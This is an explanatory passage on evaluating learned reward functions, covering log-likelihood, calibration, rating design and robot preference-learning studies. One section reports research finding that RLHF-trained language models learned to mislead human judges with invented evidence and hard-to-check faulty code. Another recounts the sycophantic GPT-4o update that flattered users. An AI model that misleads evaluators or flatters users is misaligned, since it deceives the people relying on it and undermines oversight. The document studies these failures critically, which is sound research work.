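In 60 of 100 hypothetical comparisons, the model gives the higher-scoring option a probability of 0.6, and people choose that option 36 times, exactly as predicted. In the other 40, it gives the higher-scoring option a probability of 0.9, but people choose it only 28 times, or 70%. The calibration error is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Predicting 0.9 where 0.7 is right also lowers the log-likelihood by 0.15 per answer, as in the juice example, which reduces the average over all 100 comparisons by about 0.06.

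A model that gives every option a 50% chance of being preferred is perfectly calibrated if the evaluator shuffles the order of the options, but it is useless for predicting preferences. Waghmare and Ziegel show that the expected penalty under a proper score equals miscalibration, minus discrimination (how well the predictions separate likely outcomes from unlikely ones), plus the uncertainty inherent in the outcomes. The log-likelihood therefore combines calibration and discrimination in one number, so measuring calibration error separately helps to explain a poor score.

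Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2. They converted each model's scores for the four answers to a prompt into probabilities with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options, and pooled the predictions into ten bins. They left out the domain with several right answers, as well as two models whose scores could not be interpreted this way. Well-calibrated models tended to be accurate. The correlation was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. The researchers suggest that a model's confidence is a poorer guide in mathematics because small errors can make an answer entirely wrong.

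Some of this correlation is expected because the right answers are fixed, so a model that gave each a probability near 1 would be both accurate and well calibrated. But a model that gave 25% to every answer would also have a calibration error of zero, with no accuracy beyond chance. The benchmark avoids matters of taste, so these results do not show whether a probability of 70% matches the share of people who would agree.

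Thies and colleagues note that calibration error also depends on the choice of bins and shrinks towards zero as the number of possible outcomes grows, because every probability becomes small. They advise starting with choices between two options, where they regard an error above about 0.1 as a clear sign of poor calibration. A test on one person usually has too few answers to measure calibration error reliably. If a bin contains a single answer and the model correctly gave it a 70% probability, the gap between the predicted probability and the observed frequency will be 0.3 or 0.7, and 0.42 on average, even though the model is perfectly calibrated.

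### The scale of the rewards

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes the log-likelihood, because larger reward differences mean more confident predictions, but it does not change accuracy, rank agreement or the optimised behaviour. For example, the favoured option might have a reward 1 higher than the other in each of ten comparisons, and the customer might choose it in seven.

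| Rewards multiplied by | Probability of the favoured option | Accuracy | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 70% | −6.74 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 70% | −6.13 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 70% | −9.49 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 70% | −30.00 |

All four rows describe the same preferences and lead to the same drink delivery. A poor log-likelihood may therefore mean that a reward function has the wrong preferences, or only that its scale is wrong. An evaluator can check which by fitting a multiplier on separate answers and rescoring. *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* recalibrates forecasts by replacing the log-odds x with a + bx, with a and b chosen to give the best total logarithmic score. In the Bradley-Terry model the log-odds are the reward difference, so b rescales the rewards, and a accounts for any tendency to choose whichever option appears first. If the score recovers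 after recalibration, the preferences were probably right and only the scale was wrong.

Simulations can hide overconfidence if the test answers are noiseless, as they were for the simulated users of Bıyık and colleagues. If a reward function orders every test pair correctly, multiplying its rewards by a constant greater than one always raises the log-likelihood of such answers. The log-likelihood therefore favours extreme confidence, which would score poorly on a real person's noisy answers.

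The slider model of Wilde and colleagues does not have this problem. It divides each reward difference by the largest difference possible under the same weights, so rescaling the weights does not change its predictions. The assumed noise determines how confident those predictions are.

### The assumed noise

In the slider model, the person marks a slider that runs from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise in that mark. The table gives the log-likelihood of one answer when the model predicts the middle of the slider, first for a mark in the middle and then for a mark at 0.5.

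| Assumed σ | Mark as predicted | Mark off by 0.5 | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.96 | −12.60 | 11.64 |
| 0.3 | −2.02 | −3.40 | 1.38 |
| 0.35 | −2.18 | −3.19 | 1.01 |

With σ = 0.1, the error lowers the log-likelihood by almost 12. With σ = 0.35, the wrong prediction has a log-likelihood of −3.19, hardly worse than the −3.04 of a uniform guess. As the assumed noise increases, the log-likelihood becomes less useful for distinguishing a good reward function from a bad one.

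Two methods with similar log-likelihoods under a noisy response model may still differ in what they have learned. Wilde and colleagues saw this in a simulated driving task with 160 simulated users per method. They compared reward functions learned from sliders with those learned from choices, using three ways of picking the questions. At a noise level of σ = 0.1, the slider had a clearly higher log-likelihood under all three. At σ = 0.3, the three ways of picking questions had nearly the same log-likelihood and the slider's lead was very small, but the slider still improved both weight alignment and relative reward.

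The choice of σ therefore matters a good deal. In the pilot for the drink study, the three participants each answered two sets of ten random slider questions and one set of ten random choice questions, in random order. The researchers then tried every σ from 0.05 to 1.00 in steps of 0.05. For each value, they learned a posterior for each person from ten slider answers and the ten choices, then computed the log-likelihood of the other ten slider answers under the same σ. The log-likelihood was highest at σ = 0.35, so they used that value for every participant in the main study.

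A proper score suits this job because it penalises errors in σ in both directions. If σ is too small, the score heavily penalises answers that miss the prediction, and if σ is too large, the model spreads its probability over positions that the person never uses. Researchers can legitimately compare different response models here because the answers are the same and the response model is what they want to choose.

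Thirty validation answers from three people are little evidence for choosing a setting that affects every later score. Using one σ for everyone also makes no distinction between careful and erratic customers. The chosen value is higher than the level at which the simulated methods became hard to tell apart, and Wilde and colleagues take this as a sign that their Gaussian model may be inaccurate. They propose learning σ during the interaction or replacing the Gaussian altogether.

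An inaccurate noise model can also make the held-out log-likelihood misleading about the weights. Deshpande and colleagues fitted a straight line to 100 points whose scatter grew from left to right, using a model that assumed constant scatter. The exact posterior put the slope between 0.63 and 1.07 with 95% probability. They then compared it with artificially widened posteriors on 10,000 test points. The widest, which put the slope between −0.29 and 1.99, had the highest test log-likelihood because its extra spread made up for the scatter the model underestimated. If the slope were a customer's weight on speed, an evaluator who picked the posterior with the best held-out score could not tell whether the customer cared about speed at all.

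## Asking people to rate the optimised behaviour

We can check more directly whether the robot has learned the weight on speed by showing the customer the delivery it has chosen, because the customer can object if the juice arrives too fast.

### The procedure

Customers in the drink study first took a two-question quiz on the interface and filled in a form about their preferences on five factors, such as the drink and the speed. After the ten queries for each learning method, Wilde and colleagues showed them the optimised trajectory and asked them to rate the statement "The displayed trajectory fits my preferences on the task" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They randomised the order of the methods so that no method always came last, when people may be tired.

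People rating a trajectory should not know which method produced it, because they might favour the one that sounds more advanced. Hiding the method's name is not always enough. In the drink study, customers rated each trajectory straight after answering the ten queries used to produce it, so they knew whether they had just used the slider or the choice buttons. Someone who disliked the slider might have rated its trajectory lower for that reason. An evaluator can avoid this by collecting all training answers first, then showing the optimised trajectories together, unlabelled and in random order.

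A rating of 4 is hard to interpret on its own, so it helps to mix in reference behaviours, such as a random delivery and the customer's favourite. If the random delivery gets a 2 and the favourite a 5, a rating of 4 is two thirds of the way from random to favourite. If the random delivery also gets a 4, the customer has noticed no benefit from the learning.

One way to find a favourite is to let people save one during training. In *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2024), people taught a robot arm to hand over objects and a small social robot to make gestures, and they could save a trajectory they liked in a "Favorite" box. The researchers added the box because people in a pilot study wanted to look back at earlier trajectories. An evaluator could use the saved trajectory as a reference. Another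 option is the trajectory that best matches the customer's answers on the initial form, although people may describe their own taste badly.

Showing one trajectory twice also helps, since any difference between its two ratings is noise. With only 120 trajectories to choose from, as in the drink study, two learning methods will sometimes pick the same one, so this check happens without being planned.

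### Wording the item and choosing the scale

The wording of the question determines what people judge. If a robot smoothly brings water to a customer who wanted milk, the customer might agree that it "did the task well" but not that the trajectory fitted their preferences. People should also be able to answer the question from what they see. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at first asked people whether a language model's answer was potentially harmful. This required too much speculation about how somebody would use the answer, so they replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content.

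An overall rating suits comparison with a learned reward function, which also gives a single score. Narrower questions, such as whether the speed was right, can help explain a low rating by showing which weight is wrong.

The choice between a five-point and a seven-point scale usually matters less than the wording. If the scale has length 1, the points are 0.25 apart with five points and 0.17 apart with seven. Rounding an opinion to the nearest point adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.07 on the five-point scale and 0.05 on the seven-point one. If the person's opinion already varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.2, the total standard deviation is 0.213 with five points and 0.206 with seven. Seven points are more useful when most of the behaviours are good, because they allow more ratings between acceptable and perfect.

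Asking several similar questions and averaging the answers reduces noise further. Dennler and colleagues used four nine-point items to measure how easy people found the teaching, and four more to measure how much the robot seemed to adapt. They checked that the items belonged together with Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of reliability. If the items vary about equally, it is

α = k r / [1 + (k − 1) r]

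where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between them. Alpha was 0.89 for ease and 0.97 for adaptation, which implies average correlations of about 0.67 and 0.89. Under the assumptions behind alpha, r is also the reliability of a single item. The three extra questions therefore improved the ease scale considerably, but the adaptation scale only a little. Two of the adaptation items asked whether the robot had become more competent and whether its intelligence had developed, and people apparently treated these as nearly the same question.

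A high Cronbach's alpha means that each participant tends to answer the items similarly, but the items could still all measure the wrong thing. When participants rate many trajectories, one well-worded item is often a better use of their time than several.

### Repeated ratings

The drink study collected one rating per method, after all ten queries, while Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected four per method in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*. Ten people taught a robot arm to pick up a spoon without hitting a pan, once by comparing trajectories and once by typing comments such as a request to move faster. Each person gave feedback 20 times per method, and after every fifth time they rated the robot's current estimate of the best trajectory on a scale from 1 to 5.

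Repeated ratings show how fast a method learns. Suppose one method gets ratings of 2, 3, 4 and 4, and another gets 3, 4, 4 and 4. Both end at 4, but the average height of the curve between the first and last ratings is 3.33 for the first method and 3.83 for the second. Hirota and colleagues compared their methods similarly, using the area under the curve.

However, people's standards may change during an experiment. The average rating for the typed comments fell between the fifth and tenth queries, when the robot should have been improving. The researchers suggest that this was chance in a small sample, or that people were more lenient early on. For another experiment in the same paper, they suggest that some people started with high expectations and became more lenient over time. Different people's standards may change in different directions, but neither experiment tested this. An evaluator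 could test it by including the same reference trajectory in every round, since a fall in its rating would show that the standard had changed.

### Direct comparison

An evaluator can show people two optimised behaviours side by side and ask which is better, instead of asking for ratings. This avoids the problem that people use rating scales differently. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that two good raters often put answers in roughly the same order but gave them different scores, so the researchers had to normalise the scores before measuring agreement.

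Comparisons can also separate methods that get similar ratings. At the end of their study, Dennler and colleagues asked their 14 participants to rank three teaching algorithms. The new algorithm beat an older evolutionary one by 0.56 standard deviations on the ease scale and by 1.26 in the ranking. Part of the increase comes from the ranking format, which forces people to separate options they find almost equal. Participants also ranked the algorithms by overall preference, which covers more than ease.

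An evaluator cannot tell from a comparison whether either behaviour is good, because the customer may be choosing the less annoying of two bad deliveries. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 3 for three methods to 45 for ten. Ouyang and colleagues kept the number down by comparing every language model with the same baseline, which they chose because its performance was near the middle. A very weak baseline would make the systems hard to tell apart. Under the Bradley-Terry model, two systems whose rewards differ by 1 would win 50% and 73% of their contests against a baseline equal to the weaker one, but 99.3% and 99.8% against a baseline 5 units lower.

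If there is time, it makes sense to collect both scores and rankings. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), annotators scored answers from seven language models on a scale of 1 to 5 and then ranked them.

### Ratings of the teaching

Many robot studies report ratings of the teaching process next to ratings of the behaviour, and readers can easily confuse the two. Participants in the drink study also rated the slider and the choice buttons, and found the buttons slightly easier to use (p < 0.01) but not significantly different in expressiveness. These ratings are useful for interface design, but they do not show which format led to better deliveries.

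The same applies to the 23.9% improvement in subjective scores, the main figure in the summary of Hirota and colleagues' paper. It comes from a survey after the experiment, not from the ratings of the optimised trajectories. Even opinions about the process can favour different methods depending on the question. Of the ten participants, nine found the typed comments time-efficient and only one said the same of the comparisons, but eight found the comparisons convenient and six said the same of the comments.

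People may also judge how well a robot is learning by the trajectories it shows them during the questioning. One of Dennler and colleagues' algorithms picked the most informative trajectories, whether or not they were good. In simulations with eight features, it recovered the weights about as well as the new algorithm (weight alignment, averaged over the teaching, was 0.85 for the informative algorithm and 0.83 for the new one). But the trajectories it showed were no better than average throughout, while the new algorithm's improved. Real participants gave the informative algorithm the lowest score for adaptation, though it may have been learning well.

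### What else affects a rating

Even a rating of the behaviour depends on the optimiser as well as the reward function. The optimiser may fail to find the trajectory with the highest reward, in which case the customer rates a different one. This could not happen in the drink study, because its list of trajectories was short, but it can happen with a motion planner that searches a continuous space.

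A perfect optimiser can also magnify small errors. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, shows mathematically that when several actions are almost equally good under a reward function, a tiny change in the reward can make the optimal behaviour jump. Suppose the robot has learned weights of 1.00 for juice and 0.99 for milk, and the customer hates milk. The robot serves juice and gets a 5. One slightly different training answer could have reversed the two weights, and the robot would have served milk and got a 1. Asking the customer to rate the runner-up as well, or the best trajectory for each of several posterior samples, would show how sensitive the rating is to small changes in the learned reward.

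A customer may give the learned trajectory a low rating because none of the available trajectories is good enough. Hirota and colleagues had only 32 trajectories in their user studies, and they suspect that some people wanted one that was not among them. Asking the customer to choose and rate a favourite from the same set helps detect this problem. If the favourite also gets a 3, a 3 for the learned trajectory is no reason to blame the reward function.

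Expectations can also affect ratings. The drink study had customers fill in a form at the start to encourage consistent answers, but a customer who has just written "orange juice, slowly" may rate how well the trajectory matches the form rather than how much they like it. The scale also can't show which of two methods is better if both get a 5.

### Ratings in language-model training

Language-model researchers have used the same mixture of ratings and comparisons. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained a reward model on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, then trained language models to score highly on it. Their main measure was how often people preferred a model's summary to the one written by the post's author. People preferred the summaries from a model trained this way 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times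 its size that had only imitated human summaries.

In "Learning to summarize from human feedback", people also rated summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The larger model got a 7 for overall quality on 45% of its summaries, compared with 23% for the human-written ones. The ratings showed that coverage improved most, which win rates alone could not have shown. The seven-point scale is limited, though, because a better model could not have raised the overall score of the 45% of summaries that already had a 7.

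The trained models wrote longer summaries, and adjusting for length lowered their win rate by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65% for the larger model. On news articles, the summaries from different models differed so much in length that it was difficult to compare them directly, so the researchers plotted the 1 to 7 ratings against length instead.

Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that was trained to follow instructions. Win rates were again the main measure, and people preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to the original GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons. Raters also scored overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions, including whether the model had made something up, so an answer could score well overall and still be marked as containing something made up.

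Two features of this design make the scores harder to interpret. The raters were contractors who had to guess what the author of each prompt wanted. They also prioritised helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A reward model could therefore predict the training judgements well and still lead to answers that the final raters marked down.

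Both teams also reduced the reward when a model moved too far from its starting point. The raters therefore judged a compromise between what the reward model scored highest and what the original model tended to write, which is another way the optimiser affects a rating.

Recent practice varies. Evaluators in *LLM-ReSum* (2026) completed training and calibration exercises, then compared unlabelled pairs of summaries in random order. Those in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) used sliders and were told to use the full scale and spend two to five minutes on each item. Developers get many of their judgements from ordinary users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes trying new versions of ChatGPT on a small share of users and looking at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Before that, the company runs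 automated tests, and experienced staff do "vibe checks", in which they spend time talking to the model.

### When people approve of worse behaviour

The most serious objection to all these procedures is that people may prefer worse behaviour. This matters much more when an answer can be wrong without the rater noticing than it does with drinks, where the robot is supposed to learn the customer's preference. Stiennon and colleagues mention that in earlier work on summarisation, the raters thought the model's summaries were good, while the researchers thought they were fairly poor.

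Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the problem directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training against a reward learned from people's judgements. They used two tasks whose answers they could check. In the first, a language model read a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), picked one of two answers and argued for it. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed every test (34 on average).

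For the passage questions, the researchers trained the model against two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. Pilot participants had checked programs in a similar way, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests each.

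The researchers then had people judge the models' output from before and after training, on 250 questions per task. Thirty-five native English speakers had three minutes for each passage question, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. Nobody saw the same question twice or knew which model had produced the output.

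Participants stated, in steps of 25%, how confident they were that the output was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval. Correct judgements earned more money, which gave people a reason to find the right answer. For programs, the payments also encouraged people to overstate their confidence. At full confidence, a correct judgement paid $9 and a wrong one paid $1. At 75%, the payments were $4 and $2. Someone who was 60% sure would therefore expect $5.80 from claiming certainty and $3.20 from stating 75%. The researchers warn readers not to treat the confidence levels as probabilities.

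| | Passages, general reward model | Passages, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Wrong judgements, before and after training | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after training | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness hardly changed. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase there cannot come from a change in which questions the model failed. With the task-specific reward model, people made more mistakes than they would have by guessing at random.

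Depending on the setting, between 71% and 90% of participants made more mistakes after the model was trained, and carelessness does not explain this. Participants used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after the training. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's arguments were more consistent and contained more convincing invented evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the participants wrote.

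Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, question how typical the training was. They inspected the code and found that it had cut the passages so short during training that 86–88% of them lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models were never given the passage. A language model trained under these conditions cannot learn to answer correctly, so it may well learn to sound convincing instead. The critics repeated the training with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

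*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong forum version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. They say that popular training software often shortens texts, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people without time to check a long document.

The critics make a strong case that the study exaggerates how much ordinary training misleads people, but their explanation is incomplete. When they restored the shortened passages and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. They also tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human ratings. Those ratings matter most to an evaluator because, whatever went wrong in training, people with the passage in front of them and money at stake preferred a model that was right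 no more often.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem reached the public on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

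According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy, and that the clicks probably added to the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment separating the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes.

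The checks before release did not stop it. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' reaction and later called this "the wrong call".

The two cases differ in what people were judging. Wen and colleagues asked participants whether an answer was correct, and the participants misjudged it. ChatGPT users can click thumbs up or thumbs down for any reason, including that the answer agreed with them. The thumbs are in effect a two-point scale with no question attached, so a well-worded question might have helped with ChatGPT but not in Wen and colleagues' study.

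### Possible remedies

Giving people more time might help, but Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers to the passage questions, so careful readers can evidently answer them. People spent an extra 18 seconds on the trained model's programs, which is too little to show what an extra hour would do.

The evidence for independent checks of correctness is better. The full set of programming tests caught faulty programs that people had approved. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers instead, they gave more of them, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Such checks are possible only where there is a reliable standard of correctness, which exists for a program but not for the best way to serve juice.

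Automated detectors are a weaker alternative. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. It was very good at spotting faulty code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but did little better than chance on their own model.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let expert testers' concerns block a release even when users react well. The April update is only one case in favour of taking such testers seriously, and we do not know how often their doubts are unfounded.

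Researchers could also ask people for ratings after they have lived with the result. In its first statement, partly reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The same problem could affect the drink study, where customers rated videos. Someone who was happy to watch their milk pass over a hot stove might change their mind after tasting it. Delayed ratings are a reasonable response, but OpenAI doesn't report a trial of them in either of its statements.

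## What robot studies found when they took both measures

Wilde and colleagues collected held-out answers and ratings from the same people, so we can check whether a robot that predicts a person's answers better also brings them a drink they like better. Predictions and ratings both improved when the robot chose its questions more carefully. Letting people answer with a slider instead of a simple choice improved predictions far more, but ratings went up in one experiment and down in the other.

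### Two experiments with drink deliveries

Participants took part online because of the pandemic. In the instructions, Stanford ILIAD's *Drink Delivery Experiment*, Fetch is a restaurant chef with fruit sauce on the stove and a customer, a smaller robot, waiting for a drink. Participants had to train Fetch to bring the drink in the way they preferred. The instructions stress that the slider shows how much better one delivery is than the other, not how certain the participant is. Someone who is quite sure they prefer the slightly faster of two otherwise identical deliveries should still move the slider only a little.

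The first experiment had 18 participants and compared three ways of learning: slider answers to active questions, slider answers to random questions, and choices on random questions. For an active question, the robot picks the pair of trajectories whose answer should give the most information about the weights. The second experiment had 14 participants and compared the slider with choices, using active questions for both. In both experiments, each person gave ten training answers per method, rated the resulting delivery, and answered ten random slider questions used to test every method.

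| Experiment | Training answers | Questions | Log-likelihood | Rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (18 people) | Slider | Active | −29.7 ± 1.2 | 4.2 ± 0.2 |
| First | Slider | Random | −36.2 ± 2.2 | 3.6 ± 0.3 |
| First | Choice | Random | −51.2 ± 3.5 | 3.9 ± 0.2 |
| Second (14 people) | Slider | Active | −28.8 ± 1.3 | 4.5 ± 0.2 |
| Second | Choice | Active | −46.0 ± 3.1 | 4.2 ± 0.3 |

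The figures after ± are standard errors, which estimate how much an average would vary if the researchers repeated the experiment with other people.

Wilde and colleagues predicted that the robot would learn faster from the slider than from choices, and faster from active questions than from random ones. The log-likelihoods supported both predictions, with p < 0.001 for every comparison.

The researchers had also predicted that people would prefer the deliveries learned from active questions. Those deliveries were rated higher, at 4.2 against 3.6, and the researchers count this as support, although the p-value was borderline at about 0.05. After fitting a normal curve to each set of ratings, they calculated that a random rating from the active curve would be higher than one from the other curve about 66% of the time, which makes it 1.95 times as likely to be higher as lower.

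The researchers also predicted that people would prefer the deliveries learned from the slider to those learned from choices. People rated the deliveries learned from choices higher when the questions were random (3.9 against 3.6), and those learned from the slider higher when the questions were active (4.5 against 4.2). Neither difference was significant, so the researchers neither accepted nor rejected the prediction.

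The size of a difference in log-likelihood poorly predicted the size of the difference in ratings. With the slider, active questions raised the log-likelihood by 6.5 and the rating by 0.6. Switching from choices to the slider raised the log-likelihood by 15.0 in the first experiment, where the rating fell by 0.3, and by 17.2 in the second, where the rating rose by 0.3.

Both experiments included the slider with active questions, which gives a rough idea of the noise. Its average rating was 4.2 in one group and 4.5 in the other, a gap as large as either gap between the slider and the choices. Its log-likelihood differed by only 0.9 between the groups. Comparisons within each experiment are more precise than comparisons between the groups, because each person tried every method, but a difference of 0.3 in the ratings is still weak evidence.

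### Worse than guessing

The slider led in log-likelihood, but at best it did only slightly better than guessing, which scores −30.4 on ten slider answers. With active questions, the slider beat guessing by 0.7 in the first experiment and 1.6 in the second, which are small margins compared with the standard errors. With random questions, it scored 5.8 below guessing, and the choice-trained models scored 20.8 and 15.6 below.

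This comparison assumes that the log-likelihoods are totals over ten answers in natural logarithms. Wilde and colleagues' formula does give the joint probability of all ten answers, but it shows "log" without a base, while their formula for choosing questions specifies base 2. If the log-likelihoods are also in base 2, guessing would score −43.9. The choice-trained models would still score below that, but the slider with random questions would now score above it.

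The reported scores are more likely to use natural logarithms than base 2. With the assumed noise of σ = 0.35, a perfect prediction gives a mark away from the slider's ends a probability of at most 0.114. Ten such marks would score at best −21.8 in natural logarithms and −31.4 in base 2. The reported averages, −29.7 and −28.8, are both higher than that base 2 maximum. Marks at the very ends can have a probability of up to 0.56, so base 2 is possible, but only if people used the ends a lot and the robot predicted this very well.

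The assumed noise leaves little room to improve on guessing, so the small lead is better than it looks. Suppose a person's opinions all lie near the middle of the slider, and their marks scatter around those opinions with exactly the assumed noise. Even a model with every opinion exactly right would then average −26.7, only 3.7 better than guessing. The possible lead is larger when opinions lie near the ends.

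However, a model scores well below guessing only if it makes definite predictions that turn out wrong. A score of −51.2 means that the model gave the recorded answers a geometric mean probability of 0.6%, compared with 4.8% for guessing. We can also convert the scores into distances on the slider, which runs from −1 to 1. Away from the ends of the slider, a single reward function whose predictions were all off by 0.46 would score about the same as guessing. The scores of the models trained on choices correspond to errors of about 0.85 and 0.77, and the scores of the models trained on the slider with active questions correspond to errors of about 0.44 and 0.42.

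Part of the reason may be that the choice-trained models captured people's preferences roughly correctly but misrepresented how they use the slider. In the slider model, each person has their own cut-off, beyond which they move the slider all the way to one end. Two people could have identical weights and want the same delivery but have different cut-offs. If one delivery is better than another by a quarter of the largest possible difference, someone with a low cut-off may mark 1, while someone with the highest possible cut-off marks 0.25.

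The robot can learn a good deal about the cut-off from slider answers, and much less from choices. If the model predicts a mark of 0.25 and the person moves the slider to the end, the model gives that answer a probability of 0.02, whereas a model with the right cut-off would give it 0.56. The mistake lowers the log-likelihood by 3.2 but does not affect the drink. The mixed test set does not rule out this explanation, because half of it was slider answers too.

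The calculation may also have lowered the score for the choices. A joint score averages over a sample of weight vectors, so it can be at most the logarithm of the sample size below the best vector's score. For a sample of 100, that is 4.6, so a score of −51.2 would mean that even the best of the 100 vectors averaged −46.6 or worse. Ten choices leave the weights fairly uncertain, and a small sample from a wide posterior can easily miss the few vectors that predict all ten marks well. A larger sample would tend to raise the score, especially where the posterior is widest.

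### Was the task too easy?

Wilde and colleagues speculate that ten answers of either kind were enough to find the best delivery, because most of the average ratings were around 4 or higher. They suggest trying a more complex task. To earn a high rating, the robot only has to get the top of the ranking right. The validation questions were random pairs, and many of them would have compared two deliveries that the person did not want. A robot can therefore satisfy someone without correctly predicting which of two mediocre deliveries they would prefer.

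The explanation fits the second experiment better than the first. With random questions, the slider's deliveries averaged only 3.6, so ten answers were apparently not always enough. A simple test on the existing data would be to count how often the slider and the choices led to the same delivery for the same person. If the task was easy, this should have happened often.

The rating procedure may also have hidden a difference. An average of 4.5 on a five-point scale leaves little room for a higher score. According to the instructions from Stanford ILIAD, the interface would sometimes show participants a single trajectory and ask them to "confirm" that it fitted their preferences, which invites agreement. This should affect all the methods alike, but it would push their ratings together near the top of the scale. Since nobody rated a random delivery for comparison, we do not know how much of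 an average of 4 is due to the learning.

The researchers conclude that the slider's improvement in learning outweighs a small loss in ease of use. That is reasonable if the robot has to predict what people will prefer, such as a customer's second choice when the restaurant runs out of orange juice. But for someone who only wants one good delivery, these experiments give no reason to choose the slider. The ratings did not clearly favour it, and participants gave it 3.8 and 3.6 for ease of use in the two experiments, compared with 4.5 and 4.6 for the choices.

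### Equal accuracy and different shots

A year before the drink study, Bıyık and colleagues measured both held-out accuracy and ratings in their mini-golf study and found the opposite mismatch. Two methods predicted people's answers equally well, but people gave the two methods' shots very different ratings.

Ten participants first gave the eight targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot had no access to the scores or the targets' positions, and it could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. Each participant compared 50 pairs of shots, 15 for each of three learning methods and five random pairs for the test. The robot then played the best shot under each learned reward function, and the participant rated each one from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good). The researchers shuffled the questions and the final shots. Since every question had the same format, participants had little chance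 of guessing which method had produced a shot, unlike in the drink study.

| Reward function | Questions | Accuracy | Correct test answers | Rating (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Active | 74% | 37 of 50 | 6.9 ± 0.6 |
| Linear | Active | 62% | 31 of 50 | 3.4 ± 0.7 |
| Gaussian process | Random | 62% | 31 of 50 | 5.1 ± 0.7 |

The Gaussian process with active questions did significantly better than each of the other methods on both measures (p < 0.05). Bıyık and colleagues report no test comparing the two methods with 62% accuracy, whose ratings differ by 1.7. The accuracies are also based on very few answers, and the lead of 12 percentage points is a difference of six answers.

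There is still good reason to expect low ratings for the linear function. Its only features are speed and angle, so it can only express a preference for aiming further left or right and for hitting the ball harder or softer. Its best shot is therefore always near a corner of the area the robot can reach, and it can't favour a target in the middle, however many questions a person answers. It did occasionally earn a high rating, when the person's favourite target was near the edge.

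A function with this fault can still predict random comparisons well. Suppose only the angle matters, it runs from 0 to 1, and a person always prefers the shot closer to their favourite target at 0.7. A linear function that scores larger angles higher gets a comparison wrong only when the two angles add up to more than 1.4. This happens in 18% of random pairs, so its accuracy is 82%. But the shot it scores highest is at 1.0, which misses the target by 0.30, while a random shot misses by 0.29 on average. A larger test set of random pairs would not reveal the problem, because it would only measure the 82% more precisely.

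The two methods with equal accuracy differ in both the form of the reward function and the choice of questions, so their ratings alone don't show which difference mattered. Comparing each with the best method, which combines a Gaussian process with active questions, helps to separate the two effects. Replacing the linear function with a Gaussian process, while keeping active questions, raised accuracy by 12 points and the rating by 3.5. Replacing random questions with active ones, while keeping the Gaussian process, also raised accuracy by 12 points but raised the rating by only 1.8.

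Ratings could also differ more in mini-golf than in the drink task. The worst method averaged 3.4 out of 9, so 15 answers were too few for at least one method to find a good shot. Participants had just scored the targets themselves, which probably gave them a firmer standard for their ratings than a general sense of how a drink should arrive.

### Studies that took only one measure

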